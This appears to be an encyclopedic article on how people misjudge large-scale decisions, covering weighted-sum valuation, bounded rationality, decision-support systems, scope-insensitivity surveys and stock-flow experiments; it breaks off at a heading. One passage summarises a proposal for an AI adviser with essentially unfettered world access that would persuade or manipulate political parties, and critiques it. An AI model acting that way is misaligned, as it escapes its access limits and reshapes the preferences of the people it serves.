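# Limits of human judgement at large scales and whether computer decision support can compensate

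## What large-scale judgement involves and what decision support does

Governments, companies and aid agencies regularly make decisions that affect thousands or millions of people, such as how high to build a flood wall, which patients get a scarce drug first, or how fast to cut emissions. These decisions strain unaided human judgement because the quantities are far outside everyday experience, the effects are delayed and feed back on one another, and several goals compete for the same money. Psychologists, economists and management scientists have studied how people cope with these difficulties since the mid-twentieth century, and researchers have built computer tools to help them since the 1960s. Whether the tools improve decisions is an empirical question, but it is tied to the harder question of what the decisions should achieve, because a computer can rank options only after somebody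 has stated the purpose of the ranking.

That statement is the objective, which describes what the decision maker wants a decision to achieve in a form that can be used to rank the options. Value specification is the work of turning what people care about into the quantities and weights a system needs. A decision-support system is a computer tool that predicts, simulates, ranks or advises while a person or body still makes the decision, at least formally.

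### Predicting and valuing

A large-scale judgement requires predicting what each option will do and valuing the result. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, by the economist Herbert Simon (1955), formally separates the options open to choice, the states of affairs that may follow from each option, and a pay-off function that puts a value on every such state. *Human Decision Making*, a chapter by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff for the US National Research Council, makes a similar division into options, beliefs and values. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) treats progress in AI as an improvement in prediction and keeps the word "judgment" for the effortful thinking by which a person works out the pay-offs. In its model, prediction and judgment are complements as long as that thinking is not too difficult, so better forecasts make it more worthwhile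 to find out what one wants.

The simplest way to join the two parts is a weighted sum:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a predicted outcome of an option. Each w is a weight that sets how much one unit of that outcome counts relative to one unit of another. V is the option's total value, and the option with the highest V ranks first.

Suppose a river authority can afford one of two flood plans. Plan A would save 100 lives and 2,000 homes. Plan B would save 60 lives and 6,000 homes. If a home counts as 1 and a life counts as w homes, plan A scores 100w + 2,000 and plan B scores 60w + 6,000. Plan A saves 40 more lives and plan B saves 4,000 more homes, so the plans tie when 40w = 4,000, or w = 100.

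| Homes per life | Plan A | Plan B as forecast (6,000 homes) | Plan B if it saves only 3,000 homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7,000 | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| 100 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 9,000 |
| 200 | 22,000 | 18,000 | 15,000 |

Two engineers who agree on every forecast can still recommend different plans if one values a life as much as 50 homes and the other as much as 200, and more hydrological research will not resolve that disagreement.

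A wrong forecast can also reverse the ranking, as the last column shows. If plan B would actually save only 3,000 homes, its score at 50 homes per life drops from 9,000 to 6,000 and plan A wins. At 200 homes per life, plan A wins with either forecast, so the mistake doesn't affect the choice. The weight at which the plans tie falls from 100 homes per life to 25, so the bad forecast leads to the wrong plan only for people whose weight lies between those two numbers.

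Leaving an outcome out of the calculation gives it a weight of zero. Suppose plan A's embankments would dry out 1,000 hectares of wetland, and the people of the valley would, if asked, value each hectare as much as five homes. With the original forecasts and a life weighted as 200 homes, plan A's score falls from 22,000 to 17,000, below plan B's 18,000. The first calculation ranked the wrong plan first, even though its arithmetic and its predictions about lives and homes were correct.

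The weighted sum assumes that the six-thousandth home is worth exactly as much as the first, and that saving enough homes can make up for any loss of life. Some people reject the second assumption on principle, and many depart from the first in practice through scope insensitivity, the habit of valuing a problem or benefit with too little regard to its size. The sum also doesn't account for uncertainty in the forecast. Simon lists several rules for choosing under uncertainty, and they can lead to different choices. If plan B has an even chance of saving 6,000 or 3,000 homes, plan A's results are certain, and a life counts as 50 homes, then plan B's expected score is 7,500, higher than plan A's 7,000. A cautious authority that picks the option with the best worst case would still choose plan A, because plan B's score could be as low as 6,000.

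Predicting and valuing are harder to separate in a working agency than in theory. Hammond (1980) complained that public policy often confuses fact with value, and that the resulting disputes waste technical expertise. Ashford (1988), in *Science and Values in the Regulatory Process*, traced the difficulty to deciding how much evidence should be enough to trigger regulatory action. An engineer who tells the authority that plan B "will" save 6,000 homes has already decided how much doubt is tolerable, and that decision depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. Separating predictions from values still helps identify what two parties disagree about, but it does not guarantee that the forecasts are free of values.

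### What counts as an error

To say that people judge badly one needs a standard, and researchers have used several of unequal strength.

A known outcome is the firmest test of a judgement. After a flood, for example, surveyors can count the houses still standing and check the forecast of 6,000. Outcomes can test predictions, but not how much weight a life should get. They are also a poor test of any single decision, since a good choice can meet with bad luck. For Fischhoff, good decision making means making the best of what one could know at the time. He points out that under uncertainty, better decisions lead to visibly better outcomes only over the long run. He adds that this makes real improvements hard to establish and leaves decision makers vulnerable to methods that merely look plausible.

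Inconsistency can be detected without knowing how a decision turned out. If an official says that a life counts as 200 homes, accepts the forecasts, and then approves plan B on the basis of lives and homes alone, she has contradicted herself, whatever the right number is. Fischhoff cites experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people expressed highly inconsistent preferences when the same problem was described in formally equivalent ways. Such a finding shows that something is wrong with at least one of the answers, but not which one, and a person may have had no settled view before being asked. This is a problem for any elicitation, which means obtaining people's values or beliefs as numbers through questions or choices.

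Departure from a disputed standard of value is the weakest ground for calling a judgement an error. An economist might conclude that a life should count as much as 150 homes, while residents' choices imply 60. The residents are mistaken only if the economist is right. Fischhoff observes that models of how people should decide often come from the pronouncements of economists and others about how people should want to run their lives, and that research on actual behaviour tends to assume those prescriptions are correct. He would also have researchers use people's deviations to correct the models, which may have left out something that people care about.

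### Simon's limited chooser

Classical economic theory requires a person making a choice to foresee the possible outcomes of each option, assign a pay-off to every outcome, and rank all the pay-offs in a single consistent order. Simon saw no evidence that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity, and he proposed replacing the ideal with procedures that fit the information and computing power people have. In his paper he used the term "limited" rationality. The idea was later called bounded rationality, which Schilirò (2018) describes as the hallmark of Simon's theoretical contribution.

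Simon's chooser looks for an option that is good enough. A man selling his house sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. Such shortcuts can greatly reduce the work of choosing a move in chess. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. When he searched only for a clearly winning position, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in two test positions.

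Where several goals compete, the same procedure sets a minimum for each. If the river authority demands at least 80 lives and 1,500 homes, plan A passes and plan B fails, and the authority doesn't have to say how many homes a life is worth. But the choice now depends on the minimums, as it depended on the weight before. If the authority lowers the first minimum to 50 lives, both plans pass, and it takes whichever it happened to examine first. Simon's central argument is that people in general lack "a set of weights" for comparing the parts of a mixed pay-off, so the limits he describes affect how people value outcomes as much as how they predict them. He acknowledged that he relied on common experience and "casual empiricism". His paper gives a reason to expect trouble with large decisions but does not measure how much.

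### Kinds of decision support

Business computing in the 1960s did little for people in this position. According to Arnott and Pervan (2005), in *A Critical Analysis of Decision Support Systems Research*, managers typically received reports of several dozen pages that held little of use to them. Gorry and Scott Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, thought the effort had gone into the wrong decisions. Following Simon, they called a decision structured if there is a known procedure for finding the problem, designing solutions and choosing among them. Most of the decisions that matter to senior managers lack such a procedure for at least one of these phases, and there the computer could only assist. Arnott and Pervan trace the term "decision support systems" to Gorry and Scott Morton in 1971. Power, in *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems*, does too, citing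 their article in the *Sloan Management Review*. Their working paper from February of that year still used the term "Management Decision Systems". The aim from the start was to support decision makers, whereas artificial intelligence, according to Arnott and Pervan, had long been meant to replace them in important decisions.

The field has since produced many types of system, of which four matter most for large-scale judgement. They differ in how much of the valuing they take over from people.

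A statistical formula combines the same kinds of facts in the same way for every case. For example, a formula might use rainfall, river level and soil moisture to calculate the probability of flooding. The person reading the result decides how much a flood would matter, although somebody has already judged that flooding was worth predicting.

A simulation model lets the user try out an action and follow its consequences over time in a representation of the system. In a typology that Steven Alter drew from a field study of 56 systems, and which Power reproduces, "representational models" do this. A simulation of the river valley could produce the forecasts for both plans and include delayed effects that a formula fitted to past floods would miss, such as new building behind a new wall. Its forecasts would also depend on whether its builders had correctly represented how the parts of the system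 affect one another.

An allocation rule determines who or what receives a scarce resource, and it always relies on weights, even if nobody has written them down. A rule that ranks towns by homes protected per pound spent, for example, gives lives a weight of zero. Rules of this kind work well when the objective is not in dispute. Gorry and Scott Morton claim, without giving data, that the standard formula for reordering stock outperforms most human decision makers on ordinary items. They also note that the goal of such routine operations has little ambiguity. The river authority's objective, however, is open to dispute.

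An LLM adviser is a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text, that is used to give advice. In one reply, it can make forecasts, point out a forgotten wetland and recommend a plan. The weights it gives to different outcomes are not shown as numbers that a user can inspect. If it accepts the original forecasts, considers only lives and homes, and recommends plan A, the user can infer that it treated a life as worth more than 100 homes, but not how much more or why.

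A National Academies committee on human-machine decision making judged that technology can improve complex decisions in many situations. It also warned that computer models include only some of the relevant factors, and that sensors seldom measure what the decision maker most needs to know. For example, a flood authority cares about deaths and ruined houses, but a river gauge records depth, which is only a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters. Enthusiasm for computer aids has sometimes exceeded the evidence. Fischhoff thought that decision analysis, a family of methods for combining a client's beliefs and values into a recommendation, had won more acceptance than the evidence of its efficacy justified.

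### Grisogono's proposal

Grisogono (2020), in *How Could Future AI Help Tackle Global Complex Problems?*, makes a much larger claim for computer support. She argues that human ingenuity solved many problems of earlier generations but made the world more complex in the process, until the remaining global problems exceeded what unaided human intelligence can manage. Their parts interact, so separate solutions to the parts interfere with one another. Feedback makes straight-line extrapolation misleading. The people affected adapt to each intervention, and they disagree or change their minds about how much weight each goal should have. Humans face these problems with a small working memory and mental shortcuts that evolved when a person had to keep track of a hundred or so others.

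Her main empirical evidence comes from microworlds, computer simulations in which a participant has to manage a town, firm or ecosystem. About 90 per cent of participants failed. She reports that training helps, but only within limits. These results are limited evidence about global problems. She describes the field as sparse and relies chiefly on one research programme, whose subjects were individual decision makers. A government has specialists, records and existing models, so it is hardly "unaided" in the same sense. Her thesis is plausible as a diagnosis, but the failure rate of individuals in a laboratory is not a measure of how often institutions fail.

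The support system she proposes has three parts. The decision maker would use a human interface to state goals, explore "what if?" questions and see the assumptions and uncertainties behind each answer, along with warnings about his own likely biases. An AI core would maintain a model of the problem at several scales, including the people involved, and correct it whenever its predictions failed. An interface to the outside world would gather information and run tests for the decision maker. In 2020 she considered this "well beyond" what was possible. LLMs have since made conversation in ordinary language routine, but it is much harder to build a causal model of a global problem that passes repeated tests against events.

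Grisogono keeps a human in charge for practical reasons. People can come to trust such a system only by working with it for a time, officials have experience that no database contains, and people may not want to be shut out of running their own societies. But two features of the design are hard to reconcile with that control. The outside interface has to be "essentially unfettered" to learn fast enough, which conflicts, as she acknowledges, with the safeguard of restricting an AI system's access to the world. She also hopes that the system could break political deadlock by modelling the parties and devising strategies to win them over, and she cites the manipulation of voters as a demonstration that this can work. She asks for a code of conduct to govern such persuasion. A system with that power could change the preferences that were supposed to guide it.

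She concedes that other ways must then be found to keep the system serving human needs and interests, and that defining those needs and interests is itself a controversial "wicked problem", a planning theory term for a problem with no agreed formulation. Better forecasts would not remove this difficulty, just as they would not settle how the river authority should weigh lives against homes. To keep the dispute in view, she proposes that the system display the goals, values and principles on which it operates and keep an audit trail of its decisions, which outside critics could examine.

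## Surveys and experiments on valuing large numbers

The river authority's weighted sum gives every home the same weight. Agencies also need weights for things that nobody sells, such as wild birds or clean rivers, and they often get them by asking people what they would pay, a method economists call contingent valuation. Respondents read a description of a programme, then either name the most they would pay for it or say whether they would pay a stated price. Their answers can supply a weight only if they vary with how much the programme would provide. Researchers have tested this since the 1980s, usually by giving separate groups questionnaires that differ only in that amount.

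### The bird survey

The best-known test followed the Exxon Valdez oil spill of March 1989, when the tanker released about 11 million gallons of crude off Alaska. Exxon expected the public trustees to base their damage claim on a contingent valuation survey, so it hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute to examine the method. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked people what they would pay for a programme to stop migratory waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the programme would save 2,000 birds, a second group read 20,000 and a third 200,000, roughly the range of bird deaths reported after real oil spills. Later writers usually cite average answers of $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

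A power curve summarises how weak this response is:

V = aNᵇ

N is the number of birds, V is the average payment, and a sets the general level. The exponent b gives the strength of the response. If b is 1, ten times as many birds bring ten times as much money, and if b is 0 the number makes no difference. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope b. Because the three bird counts are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the slope of the best-fitting line depends only on the first and last averages:

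b = log(88/80) / log(200,000/2,000) = 0.041/2 ≈ 0.02

With this exponent, a tenfold increase in birds raises the payment by about 5 per cent. If people valued birds in proportion to their number, and paid $80 for 2,000, they would pay $800 for 20,000 and $8,000 for 200,000. Three averages are too few to establish the shape of a curve, and the dip from $80 to $78 suggests that chance differences between the groups are not much smaller than the trend. The exponent is near zero, but its second decimal place is unreliable.

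Daniel Kahneman explained such results as judgement by prototype. On his account, respondents picture a typical victim, perhaps an exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers, and convert their feeling about that image into dollars. The number of birds is not part of the image, so it hardly affects the answer. The survey fits this account but can't confirm it, because the averages would be just as flat if respondents mainly wanted the satisfaction of contributing to a good cause.

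### The dispute over method

Both sides of the argument that followed had sponsors. Richard Carson, who defended the method in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997), had worked on the survey that the state of Alaska commissioned after the spill. He points out in the paper that Kahneman, Desvousges and other critics testified on behalf of oil and chemical companies before an expert panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Kevin Boyle, a member of the Exxon-funded team, later wrote that the team chose its questions without pressure or guidance from the company, and that it kept its tests simple because it might have to explain them to a judge or jury.

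Carson conceded that a survey can produce insensitive answers, but disputed that respondents are inherently unresponsive to how much of a good they are offered. He reviewed the formal tests, reported that most showed a response to scope, and blamed the failures largely on weak survey design. The bird survey is open to that criticism because Desvousges and colleagues recruited their respondents at shopping malls.

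A formal test of this kind, however, is easy to pass, because the difference between two groups only has to be larger than chance would produce. With enough respondents, $80 and $88 would differ by more than chance, and the survey would pass with an exponent of 0.02. The NOAA panel had asked for more, listing "inadequate responsiveness" to the size of the damage among the faults that would make a survey unreliable, but it did not settle how much response is adequate. Desvousges, Mathews and Train proposed criteria in 2012, found that nearly all earlier studies lacked the data to apply them, and turned to a 2009 survey by Chapman and colleagues. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, disputed the 2012 paper's treatment of that survey. More than two decades after the spill, economists still disagreed about what would count as a pass.

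A limited budget is one legitimate reason for an exponent below 1. A commenter on *Scope insensitivity*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, supposes that he would pay $100 to save ten swans. At that rate, saving 100,000 swans would take $1 million, which he doesn't have. Each additional sum would also require him to give up things that matter more to him. This explains why few people would pay $8,000 to save 200,000 waterfowl, but not why respondents offered only $8 more to save 198,000 extra birds, unless most of them had already reached the limit of what they could spare at $80.

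The economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman wanted a stricter check, the adding-up test, which allows for both tight budgets and declining value. Suppose a programme has parts A and B. What people would pay for both together should equal what they would pay for A alone plus what they would pay for B once A is in place and paid for:

WTP(A and B) = WTP(A) + WTP(B, given A)

In the bird survey, respondents valued 20,000 birds at $78 and 200,000 at $88. People who already had the first 20,000 and had paid for them should therefore offer $10 for the other 180,000. If a separate group in that position offered $70, the three answers could not all come from one set of stable values, however steeply the value of each additional bird declines. The test's weakness is that respondents have to believe they already have the first 20,000 birds and have paid for them. Someone who ignores that instruction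 will fail the test for a reason unrelated to how much he values birds.

### Lives saved out of larger totals

Budgets matter less when respondents judge a benefit they don't have to pay for. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) describe three experiments in which they varied the number of lives at risk. In the first two, they kept the number saved constant. They expected people to become less sensitive to lives as the size of a tragedy grows, an effect they called "psychophysical numbing". A similar effect is familiar from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, where people notice a small increase in a dim light but overlook the same increase in a bright one.

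An earlier study they cite found an exponent of 0.32 for the perceived size of death tolls in wars, so a war with nine times as many deaths would seem only about twice as large. (The paper gives "three times", which would require an exponent of 0.5.) When the researchers stated the same casualties as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, which removed nearly all of the insensitivity to scale.

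In Study 1, 54 students took the part of a government official and compared aid programmes in pairs. Two of the programmes would each supply clean water to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each of these with a domestic employment programme and a transport programme, but not with each other, and marked their preference on a scale that the researchers coded from −6 to +6. Ratings averaged 0.45 for the programme in the smaller camp and −0.20 for the one in the larger camp. When the researchers asked about the two camps directly at the end, 44 per cent of the students thought it better to save the lives in the smaller camp, 42 per cent had no preference and 14 per cent chose the larger camp.

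In Study 2, which used a simpler format, another 162 students rated the benefit of sending a water-purification plane to various camps. They read that the plane would keep about 1,500 people alive wherever it went. On a scale from 0 to 8, the average rating was 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. The students would have sent the plane to small camps 93 per cent of the time and to large camps 59 per cent of the time. These figures exclude the 17 per cent who wrongly believed that the plane would save many more people in a small camp.

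In Study 3, 165 students decided how many lives a treatment had to save each year to deserve $10 million. Sixty-five per cent set a higher minimum for diseases that killed more people. Their median was 9,000 lives for a disease with 15,000 deaths a year and 100,000 for one with 290,000. Another 28 per cent set the same minimum for every disease, with a median of 100. The students then ranked three treatments with the results stated side by side. Most ranked them by the number of lives saved, and about 16 per cent by the proportion saved.

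Attempts to repeat the first two studies gave mixed results. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, collected data five times from a total of 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. Both repetitions of Study 2 found numbing again, but all three repetitions of Study 1 found the opposite, a preference for saving the smaller proportion of lives. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for once other factors are set aside. For camp size, it was 0.14 in the original Study 1, and 0.06, 0.21 and 0.13 in the repetitions, where the effect was reversed.

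A difference in the materials may explain part of this split. Every scenario in Study 2 gave the percentage of a camp's water needs that the plane would meet. In a small camp the figure might rise from 5 to 50 per cent, and in a large camp from 5 to 7 per cent. A student asked about the benefit "to this camp" could reasonably answer with the share of the camp's problem that the plane would solve. The proportion was less conspicuous in Study 1. Ziano and colleagues discuss the comparison procedure as one possible cause, alongside respondents' ideology, their knowledge and the priority they give to their own country. The evidence supports a preference for high proportions when the format makes proportions prominent, but not a general rule that people value lives less in a larger tragedy.

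### Whether value should rise in proportion

These experiments show an error only if there is a right answer. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues hold that "a life is a life", so saving 200 people is worth twice as much as saving 100. Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015) compare this rule with other curves in *Scope Insensitivity*. In their formulas, R is the response to a crisis, X is the response to one victim, N is the number of victims and b is an exponent.

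| Curve | Formula | Value of one more life |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | R = XN | Same as the first |
| Threshold | R = XN up to a critical number, then R = XNᵇ with b above 1 | Grows once losses threaten the group's survival |
| Psychophysical numbing | R = XNᵇ with b between 0 and 1 | Smaller than the one before |
| Psychic numbing | R = XN⁻ᵇ with b between 0 and 1 | Negative, because the total response falls |

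They treat the first two as defensible norms and the last two as descriptions of what people do. The proportional rule follows from the equal value of lives, provided that each additional person costs the same to save. The threshold rule adds a concern for the group itself. They acknowledge that this concern could in theory justify choosing the small refugee camp, if respondents thought that losing 4,500 of its 11,000 people would destroy it as a community.

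The philosopher John Taurek denied that the value of saving one person can be added to the value of saving another. If a rescuer could save either one person or fifty, Taurek would have him toss a coin to give each person an equal chance. Few governments could plan a health service on this principle, but his position shows that valuing lives in proportion to their number is a moral premise, which someone can reject without making an arithmetic error.

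The premise is weaker still for birds. Someone who wants a species to survive, and has no particular concern for individual birds, has no reason to pay more to save 200,000 birds than 2,000 if neither loss would endanger the species. The flat averages would then correctly reflect what that person values. The survey could not separate such respondents from those who had ignored the number.

Contradictions within one person's answers are better evidence of error, and Study 1 seemed to contain one. Twenty-two students said that saving lives in one camp was neither better nor worse than in the other, yet they had earlier favoured the small camp in their ratings, 0.93 to 0.41, which was wrong by their own standard. But the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and Study 1 later failed to replicate.

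### Budgets and brain responses in a 2026 study

In *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026) put participants in a role closer to that of the river authority. Twenty-five people imagined that they were a UK government minister allocating money to prevent deaths from flooding. They could give up to £100,000 to each of twelve projects, six at home and six abroad. They were told not to spend money unnecessarily, because other worthy causes could use it. The total for a project is the average amount per life multiplied by the number of lives.

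| Lives saved in the UK | Average given per life | Total for the project | Most the cap allowed per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £13,175 | £13,175 | £100,000 |
| 5 | £2,972 | £14,860 | £20,000 |
| 32 | £721 | £23,072 | £3,125 |
| 10,812 | £7.04 | about £76,100 | £9.25 |

The last row is the most striking, but it is the least informative because the rules capped spending at £100,000. To treat 10,812 people as generously as one, the "minister" would have needed about £142 million. Even a participant who valued every life equally could have given only £9.25 per person. The second row is better evidence. Saving five lives at the single-life rate would have cost £65,875, which was well within the cap, but participants gave less than a quarter of that amount. Only two or three of the 25 participants chose the maximum for any of the three smallest groups. Between one life and 32, the implied exponent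 is about 0.16, which is higher than for the birds but far below 1.

The study also found a modest preference for the home country, with an average of £36,035 for projects in the UK and £31,237 for those abroad. The participants were between 20 and 37 years old, mostly left-leaning and nearly all opposed to Brexit. The authors advise caution about the spending results until someone repeats them with a larger sample, real consequences and no cap.

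The same people then lay in a scanner that tracked their brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They read 200 headlines about real people in danger, from one person to tens of thousands, and learned after each headline whether the people had lived or died. In comparison trials, they might lose credits, which were entries in a lottery for two £50 prizes. Activity in visual areas and in part of the frontal cortex increased with the number of credits at risk. No region became more active as the number of lives at risk in the UK increased, and many became less active. For lives abroad, responses were strongest to groups of 2 to 500 people and weaker to single people and larger groups, in a further analysis that the researchers devised after seeing the pattern.

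This comparison mixes the kind of loss with who bears it, because the credits belonged to the participants, while the headlines described events they could not change. It therefore does not prove that people value credits more than lives. Brain activity is also only a proxy for value. As the number of lives went up, many regions responded less, yet the same participants gave more money in total. But when the outcome appeared, the extra response to deaths over survivals grew with the number of victims in all three regions chosen in advance.

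### Thousands, millions and billions

People might also undervalue large numbers because they misjudge how large the numbers are. David Landy, Noah Silbert and Aleah Goldin tested this in *Estimating Large Numbers* (2013) by asking American adults to place numbers on a line. On a metre-long line from one thousand to one billion, one million belongs about a millimetre from the left end. About half of the participants placed numbers roughly where they belonged. Nearly all the others put one million close to the middle and spaced the numbers evenly within each half, as if a thousand, a million and a billion were equally far apart.

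The number line is a cleaner test of error than any question about birds or refugees because its right answer doesn't depend on anyone's values. The mistake also seemed to affect judgements of policy, as people who spaced the number words evenly tended to be more optimistic about political strategies that would achieve very little. Someone who places a million halfway to a billion may think that saving £1 million would substantially reduce a £1 billion deficit, when it would cover only a thousandth of it. Still, misplacing numbers cannot be the main cause of scope insensitivity, because half of the adults didn't make this mistake and the participants in the 2026 study surely knew that five lives are more than one.

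### Unit asking

If people neglect a number because nothing prompts them to use it, a better question might correct the neglect. In 2013, Christopher Hsee and colleagues proposed one called unit asking. Potential donors to a kindergarten with twenty poor children first say how much they would give to one child, then decide how much to give for all twenty. Having named an amount for one child, they may find it awkward to offer the same amount for twenty.

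Unit asking has worked fairly well in hypothetical donations. In the last of five studies in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024) varied the number of children in the kindergarten. Without unit asking, people offered an average of $39 for 20 children and $75 for 200, a difference that was not statistically significant. With it, they offered $63 and $204. The implied exponent rises from about 0.28 to 0.51, still well short of the 1 that would mean proportionality. The standard deviation for the $204 group was $931, so a few very large pledges probably raised that average.

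Unit asking gave worse results when participants played policymakers. *The potential and pitfalls of unit asking in reducing scope insensitivity* (Moche, Erlandsson and colleagues, 2023) reports three studies in which 3,442 people imagined working for an aid organisation and rated projects to treat a parasitic disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 0 to 100 for importance, priority and worthiness of funding. In the first two studies, people who first rated a project for one person, or in some cases three, gave the larger project no more support than the control group did, and often less. In Study 1, for example, the larger project scored 67 after unit asking and 72 without it.

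Study 3 found a possible cause. In the earlier studies, the single patient had belonged to a separate project in another village. When participants read about 20 children and thought first about one of those 20, support for the project was 87, compared with 82 in the control group and 80 when the one child belonged to a different project. Perhaps people who have just supported one project feel they have spent part of their budget or done their share, but don't feel this after thinking about a child from the same group.

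Even the successful version is only limited evidence of a remedy. Each of the three studies fixed the total number of people in the larger project, at 4 in the first study and 20 in the others. A higher rating therefore shows that unit asking increased support, but not that support followed the number more closely. Participants also gave the highest acceptable cost of each project, which would have been a more useful measure for a budget. Those answers were so noisy that the authors moved them to a supplement, and they showed no significant benefit from unit asking in any of the three studies.

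A spreadsheet will always multiply the value of one child by 20, but the hard part is deciding whether to value 20 children that way. An LLM adviser is less predictable because it may repeat human biases it learned from text.

### Hypothetical answers and real decisions

The main strength of these experiments is random assignment. If two groups differ only in the number they read, any reliable difference between their answers must come from that number, and a missing difference shows that the question did not draw out a response to scale. This matters for anyone who turns survey answers into weights, as the designers of some real allocation systems have done. An analyst who converted the $80 offered for 2,000 birds into a price of 4 cents per bird would value 200,000 birds at $8,000 per respondent, about 90 times what people asked about 200,000 birds offered.

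People's survey answers may not match what they would pay with real money. In his foreword to the second edition of the bird study, Boyle recalls two early comparisons between survey answers and cash sales. For deer-hunting permits in Wisconsin, the survey answers were off by 25, 33 and 0 per cent in three experiments. For strawberries, there was no significant difference. Hunters and shoppers were familiar with what they were valuing, but nobody has bought the survival of distant waterfowl, so there is no cash price to check the answers against. Boyle also describes a problem that practitioners called "fat tails", in which a share of respondents keeps saying yes as the price in the question rises, perhaps because they will not have to pay.

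Moche and colleagues report that Hsee's team also found an effect of unit asking in a field experiment with real charitable donations. Studies of public policy are further from real decisions. In the 2023 studies, the costs that people named as acceptable changed radically when the researchers stopped telling them that a normal project costs $600 to $1,000, which suggests that many participants had no figure of their own. A minister has officials who know what projects cost and can calculate the cost per life saved before she sees the choice. She also faces pressures that questionnaires don't reproduce, such as a photograph of one victim on the front page.

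To find out whether governments undervalue large programmes, researchers would have to compare what agencies spend per life in programmes of different sizes. But the cost of each rescue, the agency's legal duties and the political influence of the people at risk also vary with programme size. A large programme may spend less per life simply because vaccines cost less per dose when bought by the million.

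## Laboratory simulations of complex systems

In studies of how people value birds or lives, researchers usually tell participants what each programme will achieve. A real authority has to predict that itself, often in a system where effects accumulate, arrive late and change the conditions for the next decision. Psychologists and management scientists test this kind of prediction in the laboratory, with tasks that range from a bathtub drawn on paper to a simulated town with thousands of variables. The researchers write the rules of these tasks, so they can work out what each decision leads to, which is an advantage over surveys about value.

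### Bathtubs and department stores

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, and flows are the rates at which it fills and drains. The water in a bathtub is a stock, with the tap as its inflow and the drain as its outflow:

new level = old level + inflow − outflow

Suppose a tap adds 10 litres of water a minute and 5 litres drain out. The volume of water grows by 5 litres every minute, even if the tap's flow stays constant. Turning the tap down to 8 litres a minute slows the growth to 3, and the volume stops growing only when the inflow is down to 5.

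In *Bathtub Dynamics*, Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) showed graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a picture of a bathtub with graphs of the inflow and outflow, and asked them to sketch the amount of water over time. Dutt and Gonzalez report in *Slope of Inflow Impacts Dynamic Decision Making* that only 36 per cent answered correctly.

A wrong sketch might only mean that someone draws graphs badly, but the task in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2008) needs no drawing. A graph shows the number of people entering and leaving a department store each minute for half an hour, with one line for each. Participants name the minutes when the most people entered, when the most left, and when the store held the most and the fewest people. They can answer without arithmetic. The store fills as long as the entering line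 is above the leaving line, so it is fullest where the lines cross, at minute 13. The area between the lines is twice as large after the crossing as before it, so the store is emptiest at the end.

The participants were 173 students on an MIT graduate course, all of whom had studied calculus. Almost all read the flows correctly, with 96 per cent finding the minute when the most people entered the store and 95 per cent the minute when the most left, but only 44 per cent knew when the stock of people inside was highest and 31 per cent when it was lowest. Misjudging the areas can't explain the errors about the stock, because twelve support staff at the school all correctly picked the larger area.

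The most common wrong answer to the question of when the store was fullest was minute 8, given by 29 per cent. The store was filling fastest then, but it kept filling for another five minutes. Cronin and colleagues call the general difficulty stock-flow failure and attribute such answers to a "correlation heuristic", the assumption that a stock follows the same pattern as the flows that feed it. The heuristic works when the net inflow grows exponentially, because the stock then grows exponentially too. Public deficits and carbon emissions have shown strong exponential trends, so people may not notice the error until the flow falls, as when a government halves its deficit but still adds to its debt.

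### Carbon in the atmosphere

The atmosphere at the start of this century was like the bathtub in the example. Human activity added carbon dioxide (CO₂) about twice as fast as natural processes removed it. If removal stayed the same, emissions would have to fall by half just to stop the concentration from rising.

In *Cloudy skies*, Sterman and Booth Sweeney asked MIT students to imagine that all human emissions of CO₂ stopped in 2000 and to sketch what would happen over the next fifty years. Any CO₂ curve that peaked at about 2000 and then declined counted as correct, and 22 per cent of the 97 students drew one. The most common error, made by 31 per cent, was a curve that levelled off without falling, perhaps because these students forgot that plants and oceans would go on absorbing the gas. Among 44 business students at the University of Chicago, 36 per cent drew the CO₂ curve correctly.

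The temperature results are less reliable, because the sketches were marked against a 1997 model. In that model, warming continues for about three decades after emissions stop and then slowly reverses, and 36 per cent of the MIT students sketched something similar. MacDougall and colleagues (2020), in *Is there warming in the pipeline?*, compared newer models and found that, on average, temperature hardly changes in the fifty years after CO₂ emissions stop, though some models warm a little and others cool. Eighteen per cent of the students had drawn temperature levelling off and staying there, which the researchers marked wrong. Comparing the students' two sketches gives better evidence of the correlation heuristic. Of the students who drew both, 76 per cent gave temperature the same pattern as CO₂, which neither the old model nor the average of the newer ones supports.

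Sterman and Booth Sweeney also wrote a more realistic scenario than stopping all emissions overnight. In it, the CO₂ concentration gradually rises to 400 parts per million by 2100, or falls to 340, and participants choose which of seven emission paths would bring this about. Participants read in the instructions that natural removal was about half of human emissions, but many still believed that holding emissions near current rates would stabilise the climate.

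The researchers suspect that this misunderstanding explains much of the public's willingness to wait and see. It could well contribute, since delay looks safer to someone who thinks the concentration will fall as soon as emissions do. But someone who understands how emissions affect the concentration may also favour delay if they give little weight to people living in 2100.

### The beer game

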